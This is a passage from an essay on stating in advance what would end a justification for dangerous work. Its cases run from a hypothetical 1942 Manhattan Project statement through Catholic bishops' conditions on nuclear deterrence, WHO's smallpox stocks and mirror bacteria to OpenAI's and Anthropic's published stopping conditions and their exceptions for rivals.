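2. The German danger is doubtful if a proper search finds no large plant for separating uranium or making plutonium, if Germany's leading physicists are still working in ordinary laboratories, or if captured papers or scientists show that Germany is not producing material for a bomb. We will discount any report whose source proves unreliable.
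3. If the chance of a German bomb before the war ends falls below one in five, we will give up our emergency claim on labour and materials and tell our senior scientists why. If it falls below one in twenty, we will stop making material for bombs within thirty days.
4. We will begin the search now. If it has found no plant by 31 December 1943, the judges will count that as evidence and make a new estimate.
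5. The judges will be three people who have no part in the project and understand the science. They will see all the intelligence on Germany and all our plans, including our targets.
6. The judges may let the work continue for another reason if we have put that reason in writing, told our senior scientists and said what would end it.
7. The judges may amend these conditions, but must keep the old text and give their reasons. We will not ask them to loosen a condition while they are deciding whether it has come true.

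Someone writing in hindsight can easily choose conditions that fit the outcome, so each part of the statement needs some basis in what people knew in 1942. Both reasons in the first clause were on record by then. Makhijani, in a 1995 article on when Japan became the target, quotes a March 1942 memo from Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser. Bush wrote that using the bomb successfully "might be determining in the war effort", and that it would be very serious if the enemy succeeded first.

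Evidence from 1942 also supports the date. That June, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. By the end of 1943, his forecast would have come true or failed. Large plants were an obvious sign to look for because the Americans were planning their own. The clause about physicists in ordinary laboratories is the most likely to draw on hindsight, because British intelligence later found it easy to follow Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist. The probabilities don't come from the documents, so it matters whether different ones would have changed the outcome.

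### What the judges could have known

The judges might have had evidence to consider immediately. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular history article from Military History Now, claims that the British knew by the summer of 1942 that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two German addresses, a physics institute and a quinine factory. The article treats this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental. That conclusion is too strong, since a serious reactor programme could also begin with small experiments.

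By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme. The first reason for the American work had largely disappeared within months of the draft's date, but the judges could not have known this, so the statement would rightly have required no action.

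The first matter for the judges concerned the builder's choice of target. On 5 May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed where to use the first bomb, and most of those present favoured a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific. One reason was that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Makhijani thinks the discussion was surely speculative, and in giving that reason the committee assumed that Germany still had a dangerous programme. But under the draft the judges would have known about the discussion and could have asked whether the project now needed a separate statement about Japan. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, was amazed to learn of the discussion half a century later.

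In August 1943 the same committee reported that Germany might have a usable bomb before the United States if the war went on too long. Around the end of the year, British intelligence noted that Heisenberg's movements were no secret and that there was no sign of industrial work. It concluded that the German programme was making no progress, and the British told the Americans. The draft's deadline would then have arrived, and the judges would have had to make their new estimate.

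Groves wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, on 17 January 1944. He agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but called the evidence indirect and negative. He would not disregard the danger until somebody had explained Germany's early interest in atomic weapons and the repeated reports that it had enough raw material. This was close to an advance statement, because Groves named two things that had to be explained before he would change his mind. But he set no date, named no outside judge and specified no consequence, and he wanted every definite possibility of a German bomb removed before he would accept the conclusion.

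Under the draft, the judges would probably have put the chance below one in five in January 1944, although "unlikely" could also mean one in four. The project would then have lost its emergency priority, and its senior scientists would have learned why. Rotblat, who reached Los Alamos early that year, might have heard from them within weeks. The judges would have had good reason not to order a halt yet, because Groves had appointed a special group to gather intelligence on the German bomb only in late 1943, and much of the American search had barely begun.

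The danger seemed to shrink during 1944. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he described the race in the past tense. That change did not meet the stricter condition, because a country that is ahead may still face a rival's bomb later.

The Allies found the evidence the draft required in Strasbourg, which their troops reached in late November. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission, studied evidence from documents, laboratories, captured scientists and tests of river water for radioactivity. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. He still wanted confirmation, and Groves seems to have waited until the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists the next spring. Judges who had to be certain would have waited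 too, but a threshold of one in twenty could reasonably have let them act on the Strasbourg papers. The thirty days would then have ended around the new year.

Other thresholds change the date considerably. If a chance below one in five had required a halt, the order could have come in January 1944, when much of the work at Los Alamos still lay ahead. If the leaders had required the chance to fall below one in a hundred, as frightened people in 1942 might well have done, the order would have come in the spring of 1945. With any of these thresholds, the German danger would have stopped justifying the work before the test in July 1945.

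### What the war with Japan would have required

The halt would not have been automatic, because the draft allows the judges to approve another reason for continuing. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that the bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration". Since Japan was not a rival bomb-maker, continuing the work because of Japan would have meant relying on the draft's other reason, that using the bomb might decide the war.

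The judges might well have accepted that reason, given the losses expected from an invasion of Japan. Work on the bomb would then have continued, but the statement would have required the project's leaders to put the new purpose in writing around the end of 1944, tell their senior scientists, and say what would now end the work. Some scientists might have left, and others might have begun arguing months earlier about how to use the bomb.

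An obvious voiding condition for the new purpose would have been evidence that Japan would surrender without the bomb or an invasion. Some such evidence existed by early June 1945, about six weeks before the test. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which reported that certain American commanders then believed that blockade and air attack could force a surrender without an invasion. The judges could have reopened the question at that point, though other advisers might have persuaded them that the commanders were too hopeful. The survey's better-known conclusion, that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bomb, dates from 1946, so the judges could not have used it. Historians still dispute whether the bombs were necessary.

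Groves discussed the matter privately with the undersecretary of war on 27 March 1945. According to Groves's record, they agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. He also said that any flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Under the draft, neither man could have settled the question, which would have gone to judges whose reputations did not depend on the project.

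## Three cases in which conditions were written down

Groves never had to answer to judges like those in the 1942 draft, so we don't know how he would have treated them. But since the war, people have set real conditions for three things that could kill millions. Catholic bishops set them for nuclear arsenals, governments for the last stocks of smallpox virus, and scientists for a kind of bacterium that nobody has yet built.

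### The bishops and the bomb

In their 1983 pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace*, the Roman Catholic bishops of the United States considered whether a country may keep nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They ruled out attacks on cities under any circumstances and were deeply sceptical that any use of the weapons could be moral. But they also thought a balance of forces might protect the independence of nations that distrusted each other, so they gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9 (United States Catholic Conference, 1983).

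The bishops set three main conditions. Deterrence could serve "only to prevent the use of nuclear weapons by others", which excluded plans for fighting and winning a long nuclear war. The country could have enough weapons to deter but could not seek superiority. And deterrence had to be "a step on the way toward progressive disarmament", so any new weapon had to make disarmament more likely. The bishops also made some fairly exact judgements, such as opposing missiles that were both easy to attack and able to destroy the other side's missiles quickly, because these would be useful mainly for striking first.

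The condition about disarmament was much less exact. Bullert (1989), in *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, complained that the bishops had announced no morally acceptable rate for dismantling deterrence. Bullert wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and disliked most of what the bishops had done, but he was right about this. Without a rate or a date, readers could disagree about whether a modest cut in warheads was progress or delay.

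The bishops had said more clearly what would follow if the conditions failed. Cardinal John Krol, testifying for them before the US Senate in 1979, warned that if hope of negotiations disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to shift to "uncompromising condemnation of both use and possession", according to Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*. Such a condemnation might trouble a Catholic officer or voter, but it would not oblige the government to act.

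Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant who accepted deterrence, argued in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) that the bishops could not consistently tolerate possessing nuclear weapons while condemning virtually all use of them. A deterrent works only if the rival thinks its owner might use it, so a government that openly promised to follow the bishops' teaching on use might lose the deterrent they had accepted.

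The bishops themselves judged whether the conditions had been met. In April 1988 a committee of five, led by Cardinal Joseph Bernardin, reported that it was not satisfied with progress since 1983. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the committee found condemnation "too drastic a solution". The committee also took some hope from the meeting between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev the previous December. That June, about 250 bishops reaffirmed the conditional acceptance.

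The 1983 letter had not covered Reagan's missile shield, which he had proposed only weeks before its publication. The shield's supporters called it more moral than deterrence because it would protect people instead of threatening them. In their *Report on the Challenge of Peace and Policy Developments 1983-1988*, the bishops replied that good intentions were not enough and applied their general criteria to the shield. They asked whether it would hinder arms control, provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles, make a crisis more dangerous, or take money from the poor. They concluded that research could continue within the existing treaty on missile defence, but that proposals to deploy the shield failed their criteria.

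The bishops admitted that they could not contribute to the scientific debate about the shield. They relied on studies such as one for the American Physical Society, which estimated that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether beam weapons could provide such a defence. Bullert reports that the head of the shield programme complained that the bishops had not asked his organisation for technical information. Bernardin answered that the committee had spent most of a day with administration officials. That was little time for such a subject, though the officials were hardly neutral advisers.

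### The rival disappears

None of the bishops' conditions covered the breakup of the Soviet Union at the end of 1991, because they concerned how the United States used its deterrent and whether it was disarming, not how dangerous the rival was. Other countries still had nuclear weapons to deter, so the biggest change in the threat since 1945 did not by itself void the bishops' acceptance of deterrence.

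In 1993, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops reported in *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace* that some people thought its conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence was still valid, because arsenals were shrinking and some weapons were still needed against existing threats. Others wanted to abandon it because the Soviet threat had gone and the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to eliminate their weapons. The bishops kept the acceptance but made the disarmament condition stricter, writing that eliminating nuclear weapons should be a policy goal and not just a moral ideal.

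Five years later, 73 bishops who belonged to the Catholic peace group Pax Christi USA, about a third of them retired, decided that the conditions were not being met. *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998) gives their reasons. Deterrence was supposed to be temporary, but the government planned to spend about $60 billion over a dozen years on maintaining and developing the weapons, with a timetable that ran to 2065. It was supposed to deter only nuclear attacks, but American policy now extended it to chemical and biological weapons and to states without nuclear weapons. And although the country had scrapped many weapons, it did not intend to eliminate them all.

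The last finding depended on the stricter 1993 wording. Under the 1983 wording, large cuts might have counted as progressive disarmament even without a promise to reach zero. Members of the group had also criticised the 1988 review for failing to condemn deterrence, so the evidence of the 1990s may have confirmed a view many of them already held. But the conditions did make them argue from things others could check, such as a budget, a presidential directive and a date.

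The Vatican moved in the same direction. In 2010 its representative at the United Nations, Archbishop Celestino Migliore, said that the Cold War conditions behind the Church's limited toleration "no longer apply in a consistent and effective manner", as quoted in Patheos' *Nuclear Deterrence*. A paper for a 2014 conference in Vienna, quoted by the National Catholic Reporter, questioned the distinction between possessing nuclear weapons and using them. In November 2017 Pope Francis told a Vatican meeting that the threat of using nuclear weapons, and "their very possession", should be firmly condemned.

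In support of this view, Francis cited the risk of an accidental detonation and the catastrophic effects of any use on people and the environment, rather than going through the conditions of 1983. The American bishops had considered much the same dangers that year, when some people urged them to condemn deterrence because an accident could escalate beyond all proportion. They declined because that conclusion required "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". So the Church's final condemnation came at least as much from giving an old reason more weight as from finding that a stated condition had failed.

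It is hard to name a weapon that the United States gave up because of the bishops. Both superpowers made deep cuts after 1987, but better relations and the collapse of the Soviet Union could be enough to explain them. Congress had already cut the administration's 1987 budget request for the shield from $4.8 billion to $3.2 billion before the bishops judged the programme. No nuclear power disarmed after Francis's speech.

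The conditions did change how people criticised deterrence. Before 1983, Catholics who accepted deterrence and Catholics who rejected it could simply disagree. Afterwards, they could argue about whether the government was seeking superiority or planning to keep the weapons indefinitely. Those who wanted the bishops' acceptance withdrawn could quote the bishops themselves.

### The smallpox virus

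Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories still have official stocks of the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and Vector, a state laboratory near Novosibirsk, Russia.

WHO first planned to destroy these stocks in 1993. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, WHO postponed the destruction under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which said researchers needed the virus in case the disease returned. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, set a new date of June 1999.

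In May 1999 the Assembly changed its mind and let the two laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. It said the delay was for research into antiviral drugs and better vaccines, and for study of the virus's genes and how it causes disease. This came close to an adequate statement, because it gave both the purpose of keeping the virus and a date when permission would end.

In *Smallpox eradication* (2002), the Assembly noted that the research would not be finished by the deadline at the end of the year and authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the stocks. It would propose a new destruction date once the research allowed members to agree on one. In 2007 it asked for a major review in 2010. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the Assembly reaffirmed in 2011 that the stocks should be destroyed but tied the date to "research outcomes crucial to an improved public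 health response". It discussed the question again in 2016 and put it on the agenda for 2019.

Replacing the date with a research result made the condition much weaker. Everyone can see when a date has passed, but members can always disagree about whether a result is crucial, and the 2011 decision required them to reach a consensus before setting a new date.

Since 1999 a WHO advisory committee with members from every region has overseen all research with the live virus, and inspectors visit both laboratories every two years. The committee can recommend rejecting an experiment, but only the Assembly can set a date for destruction. Both countries that hold the virus, the United States and Russia, belonged to the Assembly when it made these decisions. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described a stormy discussion in which they wanted to keep the virus and others wanted it destroyed. As long as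 the Assembly insisted on consensus, either country could block a decision. Russia still can, but the United States lost that ability when it left WHO in January 2026.

### Fear of hidden stocks

The argument for keeping the smallpox virus rested partly on a rival threat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and described how the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon. In June 1999 the *New York Times* reported a secret American assessment that Iraq, North Korea and Russia were probably hiding the virus for military use. Russia was also trusted to keep some of the official stocks. If these countries were hiding the virus, destroying the official stocks would not make the world safe from smallpox and might make it harder to develop drugs against an attack.

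After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American investigators found no direct evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired the virus. This was a partial rebutting defeater, since it removed one of the three suspects. But the Assembly had never said how much its permission depended on hidden stocks, so it had no reason to revise anything. Inspecting Iraq also couldn't show that North Korea had no virus. Like Rotblat's German short cut, a hidden vial somewhere in the world is almost impossible to rule out by searching.

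In 2014, staff at a US government facility found 16 old, forgotten vials that were labelled as smallpox or looked as if they might contain the virus, and six contained live virus. The CDC analysed these, and WHO staff witnessed their destruction. The discovery showed that people could overlook smallpox for decades, even in a country that was supposed to keep all its stocks in one place, but it was not evidence of a hostile programme.

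In 2016 WHO's advisers learned that researchers had made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured pieces of DNA. Somebody with enough skill might do the same with smallpox, so destroying the official stocks would no longer guarantee that nobody had the virus. But the technology also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, because scientists could perhaps recreate the virus if they badly needed it. WHO's rules currently forbid making live smallpox virus from DNA, though its members could allow an exception.

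### Whether the extensions were justified

Supporters of the extensions can point to results. In 1999 there was no approved drug for smallpox. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first, tecovirimat, in July 2018. Researchers also developed better tests for the virus and vaccines with fewer side effects. When mpox, a related disease, spread internationally from 2022, these products helped to fight it. By the end of 2024, according to WHO's *Progress reports*, 128 countries had confirmed nearly 125,000 cases.

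The committee has also narrowed the reasons for keeping the virus. In 2018 most members thought that researchers did not need it for safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved, but still needed it for antiviral drugs. They were divided about diagnostic tests. These judgments show that the committee was not simply approving whatever the laboratories wanted. Supporters can add that the Assembly could revoke an extension later, while destruction would be hard to reverse without breaking WHO's rules.

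The case against the extensions is that each success was followed by more research. In 2018 the committee singled out the need for a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. The American regulator approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021, but the Assembly set no date for destruction. In November 2024 the committee recommended developing still more antiviral drugs. It had some reason to, because the mpox virus had become resistant to tecovirimat in a few patients who took it for a long time. But viruses can become resistant to almost any drug, so a programme that continues as long as another drug would be useful may never end.

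The purposes of the research have also expanded. Member states told the Assembly in 2024 that research with the smallpox virus had benefited the response to mpox and should continue. That may be a good reason to do the research, but the Assembly did not give it in 1999. It is also unclear how much of the benefit required live smallpox virus. When the American regulator approved tecovirimat, for example, its evidence of effectiveness came from animals infected with related viruses, because infecting people with smallpox to test the drug would have been unethical.

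The Assembly's own standard seems to justify the first extensions, because the drugs it had asked for did not exist in 2002. The permission is harder to defend after 2021. The committee may be right that more drugs would help, but somebody should then say which drug, vaccine or test would be the last to need the virus. Lakatos would probably have called the research progressive, since it kept producing what its supporters predicted, but good science can still continue beyond what its permission was meant to cover.

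The official stocks still exist. WHO's 2025 report gave no date for destroying them, and WHO inspected the Atlanta laboratory again between 27 April and 1 May, after the American withdrawal (WHO, 2026). In August, Asher (2026) wrote in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* that the virus remained frozen in both countries and that scientists had fiercely debated keeping it. In September, the Emirati news agency WAM reported that Russia had registered a "new" smallpox drug from Vector called Neokh-14. This is probably NIOCH-14, which WHO says Russia approved in 2022.

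### Mirror bacteria

The bishops and the Assembly both set conditions for something that already existed, and it continued while people argued about whether the conditions were met. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists proposed that mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, should not be made unless conditions set in advance are met.

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

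In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages, Kate Adamala and her colleagues explained why a mirror cell could be catastrophic. Much of the immune system works by recognising or cutting up molecules of the usual handedness, so it might respond poorly to a mirror infection. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror cell, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. If the cell could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought building a mirror cell was at least a decade away.

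They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They recommended that research aimed at making mirror bacteria not be allowed and that funders refuse to pay for it. Adding safety features to the cell would not be enough. But they did not want to restrict work on mirror molecules in general, some of which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

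Their condition reverses the usual burden of proof, which matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the best evidence leaves a 5% chance that a mirror bacterium would cause a worldwide disaster. If critics had to prove that the danger was extraordinary before anyone stopped, they might fail, and the work would continue. Under the condition, the builder has to prove from the same evidence that the danger is not extraordinary. The builder fails, so the work never starts.

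It may be impossible to prove a mirror bacterium safe without building one, but researchers can test some of the claims separately. They can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce, or study how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. If immune cells attacked mirror proteins vigorously, one reason for alarm would be weaker. Such experiments could not settle how a whole organism would behave in a forest, so the condition may be very hard to meet. The scientists accepted that difficulty because they saw little need for a living mirror cell and feared irreversible harm.

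The tradeoffs would be different if there were a rival. The condition concerns the danger of the organism, so it does not settle what a laboratory should do if it learned that a hostile state was building one. The laboratory might argue that waiting had become dangerous too, but it would still have to show that making its own mirror bacterium would help, when it could study drugs and detection methods using mirror molecules that cannot spread.

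### What has followed the warning

Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that research. Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September, and broadly agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. These recommendations are not legally binding.

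The researchers have found it harder to agree on how early to stop. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce long mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu, at Westlake University in China, reported an enzyme that could make the large RNA molecules a mirror ribosome would need. In Manchester some scientists wanted to forbid mirror ribosomes, while others thought a ban would block valuable work on drugs to guard against a remote danger.

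The dispute matters because research on a mirror cell has no clear starting point. A chemist can make a mirror enzyme for one good reason and a mirror ribosome for another without ever deciding to build a bacterium. A ban on only the last step would allow nearly all the work before it, and one reckless laboratory might then be enough to finish the organism. The ban therefore needs to cover some earlier steps too, and reasonable people will disagree about how much useful research to give up for that added safety.

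### Exactness, judges and consequences

The most exact condition in the three cases was the Assembly's deadline of 2002, which lasted three years. The date made the delay visible, because the Assembly had to vote to change it, but it did not make the governments keep their word. The phrase "compelling evidence" in the warning about mirror bacteria is vague, but the vagueness mostly hurts anyone who wants to build them. A vague condition helps the builder when work may continue until the condition is met, but usually helps those who want to prevent the work when it may not begin until then, though a lenient judge could still let the builder proceed.

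None of the cases had a judge who combined independence, knowledge and power. The American bishops had no stake in nuclear weapons, but they depended on others for technical advice and could not order any warheads dismantled. The Assembly has a formal say in what happens to the virus, but until 2026 its members included both governments that hold the virus, and Russia is still a member. The scientists who wrote the mirror-life warning understand the science, and Adamala had something to lose by signing. But they appointed nobody to decide whether future evidence is compelling, so a laboratory that disagreed with them could declare the condition met.

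The consequences differed too. The bishops could withdraw their approval, but the government had never needed it. The Assembly could require the destruction of the virus, but only through a new decision, which Russia could block and the United States, now outside WHO, might ignore. A future Assembly could set a stronger condition by letting permission lapse on a fixed date unless the members voted to renew it. If renewal required consensus, any country that wanted the virus destroyed could block it, just as the countries holding the virus have been able to block its destruction. An objecting country might do so even if the research was still important.

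These three cases cannot show whether written conditions work. They are among the few that left a public record, and nobody knows how many builders have stopped because of a promise they made privately. We also don't know how long the Assembly would have kept the virus if it had named no purpose, so the conditions may have shortened the retention, lengthened it by making it look respectable, or made no difference.

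The cases also don't closely match the duty proposed for builders, because no builder in them volunteered to say what news about a rival would end its work. The American government never adopted the bishops' conditions, and hidden stocks of smallpox influenced the Assembly's decision but did not become one of its tests. Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium yet, so the lack of a known one doesn't show that the reversed burden works best. The bishops and the Assembly also had a harder task, because they were asking powerful states to give up things they already had.

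## What AI developers have said would make them stop

The American government never adopted the bishops' conditions for nuclear weapons, but some AI developers have written conditions for themselves. Most of these are danger thresholds, levels of hazard in a developer's own product that trigger safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a student make a nerve agent until the company can reliably prevent the model from giving that help. Such a promise doesn't depend on rivals, so it doesn't cover the defeaters of the rival-threat justification, which are that the rival has given up, has fallen far behind, or would build the same thing just as safely.

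A developer can stay below all its danger thresholds and still lose its justification for racing. Suppose the builder in the worked example promises to stop if its work would add more than 12 units of harm. The work adds 10, so it may continue. If the rival's unaided chance of success then falls from 40% to 10%, the work prevents only 6.25 units of harm, less than it adds. It is no longer justified, but the builder's promise still allows it.

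The opposite can also happen if the rival's chance is 90%, because the work then prevents about 56 units of harm. A builder whose work turned out to add 13 units would have to stop, although continuing would prevent much more harm than it caused. This is the best argument for letting a developer cross its own threshold when a dangerous rival is close. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both reserved some right to do so.

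Both companies give reasons for building AI besides the threat from rivals. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up science and improve healthcare, so it would still have a reason to build models if every rival shut down. But it would need another reason to accept the dangers it now accepts because others would go ahead anyway.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI left the details to later agreements but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding in the next two years.

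This condition is about a rival, and it covers evidence against the claim that the rival's success would be worse than the builder's. Unlike most such conditions, it gives a level of confidence and a time period. The confidence threshold has odd results, though. If two safety-conscious projects each had an independent 30% chance of success within two years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 51%, but neither would meet the trigger alone.

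The clause also covers only one way the justification could fail. If every other project gave up, OpenAI would have nobody to race, but the clause would not apply because no rival would be close to AGI. Nor does the clause say who decides whether a competitor shares OpenAI's values, and a company that has spent years trying to win has an interest in finding that its competitor does not.

OpenAI later cited the promise as a reason to trust it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. People who joined or supported OpenAI partly because of the promise have a claim to know whether it still holds.

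It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the clause in its Charter that commits it to step aside for a safer project. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that it would no longer step aside. But the Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", which seems to require it to say plainly whether it has kept or withdrawn the clause.

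Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. According to Euronews, he thought the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody would have the ring. If that worked, losing the race would be less frightening, so there would be less reason to race. But in these remarks Altman doesn't say how broadly the technology would have to be shared for OpenAI to slow down.

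### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels that required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This was an unusually strong danger threshold because it required a halt.

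Anthropic revised the details as its models improved. The first version required stricter safeguards once an AI system could copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require those safeguards, and it made them a checkpoint for further tests instead. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security level, ASL-3, did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, and it activated the ASL-3 protections that month.

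Anthropic gave a reason for each change. In the second case, it argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but a company that changes a standard just before it has to meet it may be fitting the standard to what it has achieved. Anthropic did keep every old version of the policy on its website with a log of the changes, so anyone can see what changed and when.

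### Exceptions for careless rivals

The idea of such policies came partly from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. When METR introduced the idea in 2023, it recognised that cautious developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an exception for a developer that believed the risks from others were unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including campaigning for regulation. Such a developer could keep building more capable models, but should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

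The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also said the company might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own work would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

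In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its danger thresholds. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this exception. In 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

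Outsiders can check whether OpenAI's exception has been triggered, because a rival's release is a public event, and they can object to the adjustment because OpenAI promises to announce it. But under the exception, news about a rival can only be a reason to relax the standard. None of the four conditions covers what should happen if the rival later adds safeguards or withdraws its system. Either change would remove the reason for the lower standard, so a duty to state in advance what would void the justification would require OpenAI to say that it would then restore the higher one.

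Every developer can also argue that its own work adds little risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If one developer stops, it falls only to about 7.8%, so each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger. As long as all five reason this way, each gives the other four their reason to continue, and nothing they learn about any single rival will remove that reason.

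A developer's position in the race can become an excuse in the same way. If it is behind, it can say that it must catch up to have any influence. OpenAI's Charter, for example, says the company must be at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If it is level with the others, it can say that a pause would let them pass. If it is ahead, it can say that the most careful company should keep its lead. Each argument may be sound for the position it addresses, but a developer that accepts all of them will continue wherever it stands, much as Adler could explain any behaviour by feelings of inferiority. To avoid this, it has to name at least one position in which it would slow down.

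### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic did name such a position when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but it also gave up the general pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. So Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to doing the latter alone.

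This rival-threat justification rests on a forecast. Anthropic wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Moellendorf's warning about wars that rest on forecasts also applies here. The forecast could prove wrong if other developers slowed down as well, or if a paused company kept enough influence and money to continue its safety research.

An appendix on competitors describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay its work. Both apply only once a company has, or will soon have, what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, that meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

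In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. This resembles Saunders's suggestion that a racer should slow down once its lead is large enough. Clear evidence that no competitor is close would void the justification, because it counters the claim that the rival could succeed.

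In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good, as far as it could tell. Such evidence would refute the claim that a rival's success would be worse. In the third, a competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not a delay.

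These commitments go further than anything in OpenAI's exception, but they favour continuing whenever the evidence is unclear. Suppose "clear evidence" means 95% confidence that no rival is close. In the worked example, the work loses its justification when the rival's chance falls below 16%, but a builder with Anthropic's condition would have to delay only once the chance fell below 5%. Between those figures, it could keep its promise while continuing work that its own calculations no longer justify. Anthropic also needs clear evidence of its lead before it must delay, but it may resume as soon as it no longer believes it has that lead.

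The word "every" makes the second situation hard to reach. If Anthropic had four such competitors and were independently 90% confident about each, it would be only about 66% confident about all of them. One careless company, or one whose precautions Anthropic could not see, would release Anthropic from the commitment. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

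### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and later joined Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and is enthusiastic about it, not just resigned to it. He thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed. A commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company predicted the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly.

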